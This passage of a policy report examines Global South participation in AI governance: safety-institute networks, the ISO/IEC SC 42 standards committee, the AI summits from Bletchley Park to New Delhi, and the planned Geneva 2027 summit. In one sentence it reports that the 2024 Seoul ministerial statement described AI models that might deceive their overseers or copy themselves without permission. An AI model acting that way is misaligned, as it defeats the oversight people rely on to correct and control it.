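- A classification of gender-related harms, as the basis for a database of incidents.
- Guidelines for governments that buy AI systems.
- Better methods of evaluation, with ITS Rio, applied to AI's effects on Southern labor markets.
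- An evaluation of whether current language models are any use to doctors and other health workers.

The buying guidelines may matter most in practice. A ministry in a country with no AI law can still refuse to buy a system unless the seller provides test results. Aneja argued that procurement gives Southern governments a way to shape the market.

The network has published little so far. Digital Futures Lab's newsletter *Issue #32* (May 2026) reported a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance that asked for local safety infrastructure and for evaluation that does not rely on companies' own reports. It also announced a *Global South AI Safety Report*, chaired by Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate, with a first edition due before the 2027 summit in Switzerland. The report is meant to classify harms specific to the region and show where existing safety frameworks fall short. The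 newsletter gave no results from the five projects, which were then three months old.

### What laboratory tests miss

The case for building a safety network out of civil society groups is that they work close to the people who use AI. Evaluators who grade a model's replies in a laboratory do not see who reads them, what the reader does next, or who else is in the house. Aneja claims that local organizations see these things and can report risks that no laboratory would have thought to test for.

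At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of the local expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking, which translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that took the phrase literally could miss an emergency. Chenai Chair, director of the African languages hub Masakhane, warned that an AI farming adviser with a male voice could lead to violence against women where gender inequality is severe.

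These are plausible dangers rather than documented incidents. Once somebody has reported the phrase about water, any laboratory can add it to a test set, so local groups and laboratories can divide the work. But the danger from a male voice depends on the household and would be hard to turn into a prompt.

Better evidence comes from an audit that Eticas, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organization, carried out in 2019 and 2020. A Latin American government was using a statistical model to score 3.9 million children for risk. The model scored 0.94 on a common measure of ranking, which means that when it compared a child who later entered a protection program away from the family with one who did not, it gave the first child the higher risk score 94 percent of the time.

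The event was rare, affecting about 3 children in 1,000. The system suggested alerts for the top 5 percent, or 50 children in 1,000, and caught 73 percent of the real cases. At those rates, it would flag about two of the three affected children, and about 48 of the 50 alerts would concern children who never entered such a program. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had excluded that age group from the training data.

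A safety institute that tests chatbots would have found none of this. The auditors also needed more than closeness to the families. They could do their work because the international institution that funded the system asked for an audit and gave them broad access to the data. Even then, nobody published the report. When Amnesty International tried to audit a system that matches people's records in the Indian state of Telangana, it was refused access and had to publish its method and human rights findings instead.

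Aneja's argument seems right about spotting harms but incomplete about proving them. Local groups can notice that a system keeps failing certain families, but to examine the system they need a government, court or funder to give them access to it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. They audit systems for a living and would gain from such a rule, though their two examples support it well.

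Community-led evaluation is also hard to scale. At the launch, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how it could extend to thousands of languages while remaining careful and still paying for itself. Africa alone has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane works on 50.

### National institutes or shared ones

A government that wants a safety institute can build its own or share one with its neighbors. The Delhi study is the fullest comparison so far from a Southern institution, though it is more useful to governments considering their own institute than to those considering a shared one. It maps the structure, aims and functions of institutes in eleven jurisdictions, chosen to cover every region, according to *AI Safety Institutes in the Global South*, a page from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the German foundation that funded the work. The study concludes that Southern governments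 cannot simply copy existing institutes. They have less money and face different risks because of low digital literacy and local forms of bias, and the richer institutes are themselves shifting their focus from safety toward innovation.

The study recommends that an institute include civil society and other outside groups in its governance, spend scarce resources selectively, and seek more representation in international safety work. All three recommendations would suit a national or a regional body.

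The main argument for sharing is that countries can get more from scarce computing power, data and specialists by pooling them, a case Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes for Southern countries in general. Because languages cross borders, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could also share one good Kiswahili test set instead of each writing its own. Fifty-five governments negotiating together also have a better chance than a single small state of getting a foreign company to open its model to testers.

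The EU's AI Office is the only regional body in the Delhi study's sample, and it is an unusually favorable case because, as Sengupta notes, it is the only one of these institutes with powers to enforce a law. The African Union and ASEAN have no comparable AI law, so a shared institute there could publish test results showing a serious problem and still have to wait for each government to act. A national institute has more direct access to a regulator.

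Shared institutes can also reproduce inequality within a region. Segun and colleagues worry that technology companies will favor the African languages with the most commercial value. A continental institute with test sets in 25 languages could easily do the same to save money, and it would probably put the host country's concerns first.

Whether a country should have its own institute or share one seems to depend largely on its size. India has 22 official languages and a larger population than all of Latin America, so its national institute already works on a regional scale. Brazil could justify a national institute too. For a country with a handful of AI specialists, a shared institute is more realistic. It could perhaps follow India's hub-and-spoke model, with testing in one place and a small team in each capital to assess local harms and work with the regulator.

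Sharing work through networks saves effort only if there are few networks. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras center that co-founded the Global South Network, raised this issue at the network's launch, noting that other safety networks were starting at the same time in Africa, in China and through the UN. He asked them to coordinate rather than compete, and to focus on problems that no country can solve alone.

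The Global Center's workload suggests that he had reason to worry. Its team of 13 produces the Global Index, co-leads the African Hub, helps run the Global South Network and serves as secretariat for a group of African and Asian policymakers. The Hub's register of harms to women and the Network's classification of gender harms overlap heavily, though the Global Center works on both and can at least keep them compatible. Losing a single grant or a few staff members would set back several of these bodies at once.

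## The ISO/IEC committee on artificial intelligence

SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, is open to the national standards body of any country that belongs to either organization. A country does not need a safety institute, or an invitation from countries that have one, to help write AI standards there. About a third of the committee's members come from developing countries, a larger share than in the Network, but far fewer of the people who draft its texts and run its working groups come from the South.

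### How a standard gets written

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the committee's best-known standard. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments and internal checks through which an organization controls the AI it builds or uses. Auditors can certify organizations against it, but it does not limit what a model may do. Like most SC 42 standards, it was developed in six steps.

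1. Preparation. SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management standard in October 2019 and approved a study justifying the project in April 2020, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), its parent committee. People who join at this point help decide whether there will be a standard at all.
2. New proposal. The proposer submits a scope and an outline, and usually names an editor. Participating members then vote. Under the long-standing rules, two-thirds of those voting must agree and at least five must promise to supply an expert. The 42001 project had its approval by October 2020. The proposer has the most influence here, because everyone else reacts to the outline.
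3. Working draft. SC 42 gave the project to its working group on foundational standards, which Paul Cotton of Canada convened. In a working group, the editor prepares the text, experts send in changes, and the convenor judges when they agree. Experts usually have to suggest replacement wording, which favors those with time to write it.
4. Committee draft. National committees study the text and send comments, which the editor and experts go through at meetings. A country can comment without attending, but it then relies on others to defend its point.
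5. Draft international standard. National members of ISO and IEC vote on a nearly finished text, including members that took no part in SC 42. It needs the approval of at least 75 percent of those casting a vote, according to ISO (2026). A final draft may then go to a confirming vote with the same threshold.
6. Publication. For 42001, this came just over four years after SC 42 created the advisory group.

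The committee's chair, Wael William Diab, sums up the voting rule as "one country one vote". Uganda's vote therefore counts as much as Germany's, but the decisive ballots come after other people have chosen the subject and written the text. At that stage, a country can accept the draft, ask for changes or vote against it.

Developing countries might be able to block a draft standard in SC 42 by voting against it together. If all 49 participating members (the total in September 2025) voted and nobody else did, 13 votes against would block the draft. Developing countries would have about 16 votes if they made up a third of those members. There is no sign that Southern members have ever organized such a bloc in SC 42, and it would be hard to do. They would need experts even to block a draft, because ISO's rules disregard negative votes that come without technical reasons, and they would still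 need someone to write a better standard.

ISO lists 29 outside organizations as liaisons to SC 42, which cannot vote but can see documents and contribute to drafts. Ten of them are European, including the European Commission, the European Parliament and the European trade union confederation. None is a regional body from Africa, Latin America or Asia. The OECD, also a liaison, proposed a project that SC 42 then took up. European countries can also influence SC 42 through their own regional AI standards committee, which develops some texts jointly with it. The African Union has no comparable route into SC 42, although nothing obvious prevents it or the African standards organization from applying to become a liaison.

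### Members

SC 42 has grown quickly. It had 22 participating members in 2019, according to the committee's slides, and ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020. The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating and 26 observing members as of September 2025.

The same plan puts developing countries at 33 percent of the membership, or about 25 of the 75 national bodies. It does not define "developing country" or separate participating members, which vote, from observers, which can only comment. The share among voting members could therefore be lower.

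In 2024 the committee had about 40 participating members. By an approximate count, at least 11 were Southern both by income and by the Group of 77's list: China, India, Malaysia and the Philippines in Asia; the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe in Africa; and Brazil and Ecuador in Latin America. The Group's list also includes Saudi Arabia and Singapore. The South therefore had roughly a quarter to a third of the votes, depending on the definition, and leaving out China lowers the share only slightly.

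### Who runs the committee and edits its texts

ANSI, the American standards body, provides the secretariat, which circulates documents, organizes ballots and prepares meetings. ANSI also provides the secretariat of the parent committee, JTC 1. Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 since its foundation in 2017, and his current term lasts until the end of 2027. Although the rules require the chair and the secretariat to act neutrally, both manage the committee's time and agenda.

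Each working group has a convenor, and groups shared with another committee often have one from each committee. The business plan lists 15 convenor posts. Ireland holds three, more than any other country. China convenes the group on computational methods, and South Africa's Avashlin Moodley jointly convenes the one on natural language processing. Moodley represents ISO's language committee rather than SC 42, so China is the only Southern country among SC 42's own 11 convenors.

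Editors probably have more influence than anyone else over the wording of the committee's documents. In October 2024, SC 42 reappointed the holders of 27 editorships (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). Britain, Germany and Japan each had four. India and China each had two, and no other country in the Global South had any.

| Role in SC 42 | Total | Southern | Southern without China |
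|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Convenors, September 2025 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Editorships renewed, October 2024 | 27 | 4 | 2 |
| New proposals sent to ballot, October 2024 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The Southern share of editorships was 18 percent in October 2020, when India and China each held one of the 11 that SC 42 renewed, and 15 percent in 2024. These numbers are too small to show a decline, but there is no sign that more members have brought more Southern editors.

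### Where India did better

New proposals are the exception in the table. At its October 2024 meeting near Paris, SC 42 agreed to send six proposals to a ballot. Three of these had Indian nominees for editor, and one had a Chinese nominee.

| Subject of the proposal | Proposed editor from | Objections to holding the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Describing machine learning models | China | Britain, United States |
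| Removing personal details from training data | India | United States |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, Britain, United States |
| Quality of generative AI's output | India | Australia, Britain, Germany, United States |
| Template for recording ethical implications | South Korea | Britain, Germany |
| Teamwork between humans and machines | Japan | None |

The United States provided the chair and the secretariat, but it objected to all four Southern proposals and lost each time, so equal votes clearly helped the Southern states. Two of the Indian proposals drew more objections than the Chinese one did, so the objections do not look like a campaign against China. Britain also objected to the Korean proposal and to two routine schedule changes.

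At least two of the four proposals seem to have passed the ballot, because the 2025 business plan lists model descriptions and the quality of generative AI's output among SC 42's new areas of work. This is agenda-setting, the highest rung on the ladder of participation. But an American or German committee could just as easily have proposed the same subjects, since none is specific to Indian languages or Indian forms of discrimination.

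Brazil abstained on all six proposals. This may have been deliberate, or the delegation may not have had enough experts at home to form a view on each subject.

### What taking part costs

Under the ISO/IEC rules, the total cost of standards work includes direct spending by national bodies, the offices in Geneva, travel, and experts' time. Members' dues pay for most of the Geneva offices. ISO scales its dues to the size of a country's economy, so dues are probably not the main obstacle for a poor country that is already a member.

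ISO and IEC do not pay the experts who draft standards, so these experts need time off from their employers or must work in their own time, often for years. SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025, and its business plan lists "call fatigue" among the problems caused by growth. A country with three AI specialists could follow only a few of those projects closely.

A national committee also has to find experts, register them with the right groups and agree on a position before each vote. This takes a lot of work even for a large country like India. In the summer of 2024, the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) reviewed its experts group by group. Its *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* contains 77 registrations by 37 people. The bureau noted "no further response" beside nearly half of the registrations. It proposed to remove most of these experts unless they replied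 by August 16 and began to contribute.

India still had many experts. SC 42 has more than 800, or about 16 for each participating member. But only a few people did India's work. One of them, C. Anantaram, took part in a personal capacity and belonged to six groups. In the group on functional safety, which covers AI in machinery and industrial controls, India had one registered expert, who had not responded.

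Most of the others worked for universities, Indian IT companies such as Infosys and TCS, or the Indian offices of foreign firms. The proposed editor for generative AI's output worked at ABB India, part of a Swiss-based company, and an Indian co-editor of a standard on verification worked at Intel India. Intel is also a member of the American national committee, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, so a single company's staff can contribute through two countries. An editor's nominating country is therefore a poor guide to whose interests the editor knows best, though this does not prove that Intel's Indian staff follow instructions from California.

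Experts on a national committee see draft standards free, but a small company, charity or legislator outside it normally has to buy the published text. *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, from the online shop iTeh Standards, offers 45 of the committee's publications, most of them only in English. In April 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make its standard on AI terminology free. That helps somewhat, because 42001 relies on the terminology standard for definitions, but a company seeking certification still needs 42001 itself.

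### ISO's help for developing countries

ISO's action plan for developing countries offers training, advice to national standards bodies and some sponsored places at meetings. Food-safety standards have a dedicated trust fund for similar purposes, whereas ISO's help has to cover everything from AI to building materials.

ISO also encourages twinning, in which an experienced standards body shares a post with a less experienced one and trains it. In February 2025, ISO's management board approved such an arrangement between Sweden and Ghana for the secretariat of the committee on menstrual products (ISO, *TMB Resolutions 2025*, 2025). Twinning directly addresses the shortage of Southern convenors and editors, because the junior partner learns by doing the work. SC 42's business plan does not list any posts as twinned.

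Remote attendance reduces travel and visa problems. About 250 people attend each of SC 42's full meetings, half of them online. The rules have also become simpler. On October 5, 2026, a single set of ISO/IEC rules replaced the previous rules and their three supplements, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026). Newcomers now have less procedure to learn, but this does not increase the number of people with time to edit a standard.

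Experts from the Global South do reach senior posts elsewhere in ISO. Kenya's delegation to the 2025 general assembly in Kigali included a former ISO president, Eddy Njoroge, and Caroline Outa, chair of the committee on conformity assessment, according to The Star's *Kenya champions global trade standards at ISO assembly in Kigali* (2025). Outa's committee shares a working group with SC 42 on how AI certification schemes should operate. The group's convenors come from Switzerland and Australia, but Kenya is closer to this work than SC 42's list of officers suggests.

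### Büthe and Mattli's theory

In their 2011 book *The New Global Rulers*, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that a country's influence in ISO and IEC depends on how well its domestic standards system fits the international one, and that a large economy and good engineers are not enough.

Büthe and Mattli argue that a country does best in ISO and IEC if its companies hear about new projects quickly and can agree on a single position in time. Both organizations expect one national body to speak for each country, and changes are easiest to make early, before other members have settled on an approach. European countries mostly have a central standards body with committees beneath it, which suits this process. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organizations, which makes it harder to pass information down to companies and a common position back up.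 Büthe and Mattli's surveys of American and European companies broadly supported the theory.

SC 42 fits the theory only partly. The theory predicts results like Ireland's three convenorships and Germany's four editorships. American control of the chair and secretariat looks like a counterexample, but American companies have a single national committee for SC 42, so the United States is less fragmented in this field than the theory assumes.

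India's standards bureau knew which experts were active in which group, pressed the others for an answer, and kept several people in place to support Indian proposals. It had scheduled a meeting of its AI committee for September 3, 2024, and five weeks later three Indian proposals went forward at SC 42. The review may not have caused this success, since some of the proposals were already under way. Still, a country without such a committee would have struggled to prepare three outlines, nominate three editors and defend them against American objections.

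India has not turned this into leadership of the working groups. The committee's published lists of present and past convenors, which go back to its early study groups, include no Indians. Convenors often serve for years and need steady support from an employer, so India may be at an earlier stage. SC 42's full meeting in Delhi in 2025 at least suggests that the bureau intends to stay involved.

China is a less straightforward case. Its state-run standards administration can coordinate companies and research institutes, which should give it the single voice that the theory recommends. Beijing hosted SC 42's first meeting in 2018, and China has held the convenorship of the computational group since it began. A Chinese nominee also chairs ISO's language committee, SC 42's partner on natural language processing. Yet China had only half as many editorships as Germany in 2024, despite its strength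 in AI. Good coordination may have brought China posts more easily than drafting work, or its experts may put more effort into national standards and other international bodies, but the committee's records don't show which explanation is correct.

Uganda is the hardest case for the theory. It was a participating member in 2024 and has a capable standards bureau. According to ISO, the bureau runs the secretariat of another ISO subcommittee, whose chair is also Ugandan. But no Ugandan was among the convenors or the renewed editors. Much of Uganda's visible work on AI standards is adopting standards that SC 42 has already published. The Uganda National Bureau of Standards' *Work Plan for the Development of Uganda Standards* for the first half of 2026 includes the committee's 2022 framework for machine learning systems.

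Kenya went further and drafted a code of practice for AI applications, which KEBS opened for comment in April 2024 (*Public Review Cover Letter DKS 3007_2024_AI Code of Practice*, 2024). But parts of its scope, as given in Product Compliance Institute's *Kenya* (2024), repeat ISO/IEC 42001 and an earlier SC 42 report on trustworthy AI almost word for word. Borrowing is sensible for a small committee and makes Kenyan rules compatible with foreign ones. It also means SC 42's choices can reach Kenyan companies through a national document.

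Büthe and Mattli's theory explains how a country turns expertise into influence, but it largely assumes the country has that expertise. India has large IT companies that can lend people to a committee, and its bureau makes use of them. An equally well-organized Ugandan bureau would still have far fewer AI companies and laboratories to ask. India would probably benefit most from keeping more of its registered experts active and putting one forward as a convenor. Uganda would gain more from a twinned editorship and paid time for two or three specialists, concentrated on a single project that matters to it.

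### The ITU and the Seoul summit

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that also writes AI standards, has 194 member states, so nearly every Southern country already belongs. Companies and universities can join for a fee and help draft standards, but only states can vote in a formal ballot. This suits a country with a strong telecommunications ministry and a weak standards bureau, because the ministry can send and instruct its own delegate without first assembling a national committee of companies and researchers.

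The ITU gives Southern states fuller membership and more direct control of their delegates than SC 42 does, but a much smaller advantage in drafting, because governments still need someone to write the proposals. A ministry that sends one official to vote will have much the same problem as Uganda's bureau in SC 42, and companies with engineers to spare will supply much of the text.

ISO, IEC and the ITU held a joint summit on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025. In their statement, they promised to bring in a wider range of participants and help build skills, but the statement did not change the voting rules or the allocation of posts in SC 42.

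## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

A government needs far fewer experts for an AI summit than for SC 42. The host sends out invitations and circulates a declaration, and ministers or heads of government decide whether to endorse it. The four summits so far were held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The number of countries endorsing the main declaration rose from 28 to 90. None of the four declarations is binding, but the summits also led to the Network, several sets of company promises and a scientific report on AI safety. Smaller groups with fewer Southern members usually did that work.

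### Who signed

| Text | Countries | On the Group of 77's list | Without China | Southern share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, declaration | 28 | 12 | 11 | 43% |
| Seoul, leaders' declaration | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Seoul, ministers' statement | 27 | 10 | 10 | 37% |
| Paris, first count | 58 | about 17 | about 16 | 29% |
| New Delhi, final list | 90 | 42 | 41 | 47% |

The table leaves out the EU and other organizations that signed in their own name. The number of Southern countries more than tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, but their share hardly rose, because European countries joined too. Six EU members took part at Bletchley Park, while all 27 endorsed the New Delhi text.

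Britain chose the guests for the first summit, who included China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Every country at the summit agreed to the declaration. On the second day, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of only ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies to discuss how governments and developers should test new models. Singapore was the only Southern country represented. The statement on testing therefore involved Inflection AI, an American start-up, but not India.

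The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They also agreed to link their safety institutes, so the Network's members, except Kenya, come from a guest list that Britain drew up for one afternoon's discussion in 2023.

Ministers from a wider group of countries met on the second day in Seoul. Mexico and New Zealand joined their statement, but three countries that took part at Bletchley Park (Brazil, China and Ireland) are not listed on it. Their absence is weak evidence that they refused, since a ministry may not have sent anyone senior enough to sign.

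The refusals in Paris were explicit. China, India and the African Union Commission signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), which gives the French presidency's higher count of signatories, reports that the two governments cited national interests and concerns about regulation. Britain, which had hosted the first summit, and the United States, its closest ally, were the first Western governments to reject a summit text.

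Both signed in New Delhi a year later. Published totals of signatories vary because countries kept joining and some reports counted organizations as countries. The 88 signatories on February 21 were 86 countries and two organizations, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

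The list includes most of South Asia and 12 African countries, up from three African countries at Bletchley Park. Major absences include South Africa, Argentina, Pakistan and Vietnam, as well as Nigeria and Türkiye, the only Bletchley Park countries not on the list. Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States all endorsed the text, which suggests that it committed them to very little.

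### Who wrote the texts

The host, sometimes with a co-chair, manages the drafting. Britain hosted the Bletchley Park summit, South Korea and Britain co-chaired the one in Seoul, and France organized the Paris summit with India as co-chair. The negotiations were mostly private, so it is hard to tell which country proposed which sentence.

Two documents from the Council of the European Union, where the EU's governments meet, give some idea of the timetable. On February 4, 2025, six days before the Paris summit, the Council's staff asked member states to approve the finished statement by written procedure, without a meeting (Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025). A year later, EU delegations received a revised draft of the Indian declaration nine days before the declaration's date (Council of the European Union,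 *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). That draft is almost identical to the final text. Later edits corrected some grammar and punctuation and filled in the list of countries.

A government that wanted a new subject in the New Delhi declaration therefore had to raise it before February 10. The word "revised" implies an earlier round of comments, but there seems to be no public record of who took part.

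India clearly gained from hosting. It chose the themes and managed the text, which puts it on the top rungs of the ladder of participation. There is much less evidence that Bhutan or Mozambique had more influence over the wording in New Delhi than Rwanda had at Bletchley Park. Most Southern states went from being absent to endorsing a text that another government had written.

### The four declarations compared

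| Subject | Bletchley Park | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | Yes, mainly cyber and biotechnology | Yes, chemical and biological weapons | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, in some detail | No | No |
| Bias and language | Bias only | Language only | Language and gender equality | Neither |
| Jobs | Employment as an area of risk | Retraining | Labor markets | Retraining |
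| Access to computing power | Only general help with skills and capacity | AI resources for small firms and researchers | Wider access, less market concentration | A main theme |
| Environment | AI as a help with climate and energy | Energy and resource use | A main theme | Energy efficiency |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if someone misused them or their developers failed to control them. This warning is the best-known passage from any of the summits. The declaration also mentions bias, privacy and the digital divide, and supports help for developing countries, but its closing agenda for future work covers only safety risks and how to test for them.

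The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went into more detail, describing models that might deceive their overseers, copy themselves without permission or help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The ministers planned to propose thresholds at which such risks would become severe, for consideration before the Paris summit. Their statement had three parts of similar standing, on safety, innovation and inclusivity. They also agreed that test methods should take account of different languages and cultures, and Kenya and Singapore later did much of the Network's work on this.

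The main text in Paris then left out severe risks. The signatories called for wider access to AI, warned against market concentration and gave prominence to work and the environment. The thresholds planned in Seoul did not appear. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The change of subject in Paris was the largest at any of the summits. It matters for judging New Delhi because it happened in a rich country, and the Paris declaration had the lowest Southern share of the four main ones.

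### The New Delhi declaration

India organized its summit around seven themes, which it called chakras. The declaration has a short passage on each, and nearly every passage ends with a new document or platform:

- **Democratizing AI resources:** a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources.
- **Economic growth and social good:** a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy.
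- **Secure and trusted AI:** the Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, benchmarks and good practice.
- **Science:** a network through which research institutions can pool what they have.
- **Social empowerment:** a platform for exchanging experience.
- **Human capital:** principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development.
- **Resilience, innovation and efficiency:** principles for energy-efficient systems and a playbook on infrastructure.

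The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of about two pages. In most cases the countries only "take note" of the new document, a diplomatic phrase that does not commit them to using it.

The first theme has the best claim to be a Southern priority. Okolo and Raji report that 27 percent of people in low-income countries have access to the internet, and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centers. A country with so little infrastructure can't train a large model and may struggle even to run one. At Bletchley Park, governments treated this shortage as a matter for development aid. The New Delhi text put it first, and the United States and China both endorsed that text, though neither promised any computing power in it.

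Companies made separate promises at the New Delhi summit. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Developers are to share anonymized statistics on how people use their models, which could help governments see which jobs and skills are changing. They are also to improve their testing in more languages and local settings.

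The second commitment addresses a problem that the Network had documented in its trials in Kiswahili and other languages. Developers can run multilingual tests before they release a model, and can cover many more languages than the institutes have the staff to test. But the companies choose the languages and can withhold bad results. The usage statistics have a similar weakness. They were also not a wholly new idea, since Anthropic had been publishing figures of this kind for a year.

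The promises companies made in Seoul were stricter on paper than the New Delhi commitments. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI of China and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to set limits on severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not stay within them. The New Delhi commitments include no comparable promise to stop, but they cover work and language, which matter to many countries that have no frontier developer to regulate.

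### A wider agenda or a weaker one

Supporters of the New Delhi summit see it as a correction to the earlier summits, which they say dealt with the fears of countries that already had advanced AI, while most of the world was worried about not having it at all. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the hope that middle powers could shape AI and keep its benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. The article describes the results as mixed, with a lot of investment announced but few binding commitments.

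Critics see a loss of focus on safety, and the wording of the New Delhi declaration supports them. The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". Its passage on security recognizes "industry-led voluntary measures" and calls for a better understanding of "potential security aspects", but gives no example of either. By February 2026 models were far more capable than those that had worried governments at Bletchley Park, so reduced danger is an unlikely explanation for the omission.

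Both readings seem right, but the first needs qualifying because the agenda widened toward the benefits of AI and access to it, not toward the harms that Southern researchers describe. The declaration leaves out most of the African risks that Segun and colleagues list, such as fraud and election interference, and it doesn't mention language, discrimination or human rights. The Bletchley text at least covers deceptive content, privacy and bias, so it would be more useful to someone who wanted governments to take deepfake scams in Ghana seriously.

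One likely reason is that India, as host, had to satisfy 90 countries, including the two that refused to sign in Paris, and so had to remove whatever any of them disliked. India may also have preferred a text about growth, as many governments would. The drafts don't show how much each reason mattered. Evidence from other bodies is also needed to tell whether wider membership itself changes which risks get priority.

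Governments continued to work on severe risks outside the summits, mainly through the Network and their own institutes, but most of the countries that signed in New Delhi are not members of the Network. Nigeria and Indonesia could discuss loss of control with the United States at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, but they have had fewer such chances at the later summits.

### The International AI Safety Report

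The summits' main scientific product, the *International AI Safety Report*, has kept attention on severe risks. Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned a review of the evidence on advanced AI, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, where ministers looked forward to the final one. States also agreed to support further reports, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

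Two groups matter for representation. The first is an advisory panel, to which each participating government nominates one person. For the first edition, 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN made nominations. The 30 were the countries from Bletchley Park plus Mexico and New Zealand. Twelve of them, or 40 percent, are on the Group of 77's list, or 11 if China is excluded. India nominated Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Panel members comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in.

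The writers are the second group, and very few of them work in the South. Of the roughly 30 writers of the first edition, only two, by an approximate count, were based in a Southern country, one in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. The rest worked mainly at universities and research institutes in North America and Europe. One of them, Okolo, brought some knowledge of the South, though she worked at the Brookings Institution in Washington at the time.

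The project grew slightly, from 96 experts in the first edition to more than 100 in the second. The share from the Global South does not appear to have changed much. Most of the same governments nominated the panel, so the Southern share of its members probably stayed near two-fifths, and most writers for the 2026 edition again worked in North America and Europe. There seems to be no official breakdown by region, so a small shift would be easy to miss.

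The gap between the panel and the writing team resembles the one between members and editors in SC 42, but is easier to fix. The chair can appoint a writer in Nairobi or São Paulo without a ballot and needs only money for that person's time. The UN Scientific Panel has a different procedure, in which the General Assembly appoints the members.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. The Global South will then have hosted two of the six summits if it is defined by Group of 77 membership, but only India's if it is defined by income.

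The theme of the Swiss summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with equal weight given to prosperity for all and to responsible, safe use. That would bring safety back as one of two stated priorities, though in general terms. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out sponsor influence on the agenda.

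On paper, consultation is broader than for the earlier summits. The organizers plan preparatory events, called "Road to Geneva", that are open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). In July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti promised that the participation of developing countries would be one of the summit's themes (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026).

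An early consultation had already taken place in Zurich in April, with an invitation-only roundtable and an open call for written comments, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026). The organizers' own report, ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), concluded that the summit's legitimacy would depend partly on "meaningful Global South participation". It also advised the Swiss to aim for a few practical results and a system for following them up, which would be a real change from New Delhi. Open events help people who can attend, but the published plans do not mention travel funding for Southern participants or specify which governments will have a say in the final text.

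### The Manchester Compact

Britain has a separate plan that returns to the concerns of Bletchley Park. It holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham first proposed using it to broker a global agreement on AI in September 2026, with Britain as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Burnham gave the plan a name and some content on November 30. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the "Manchester Compact" would have four parts:

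1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public, for instance in medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first part is about loss of control, which has been missing from the main summit declarations since Seoul. Burnham wants the international agreement before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so the Compact is a priority for the government.

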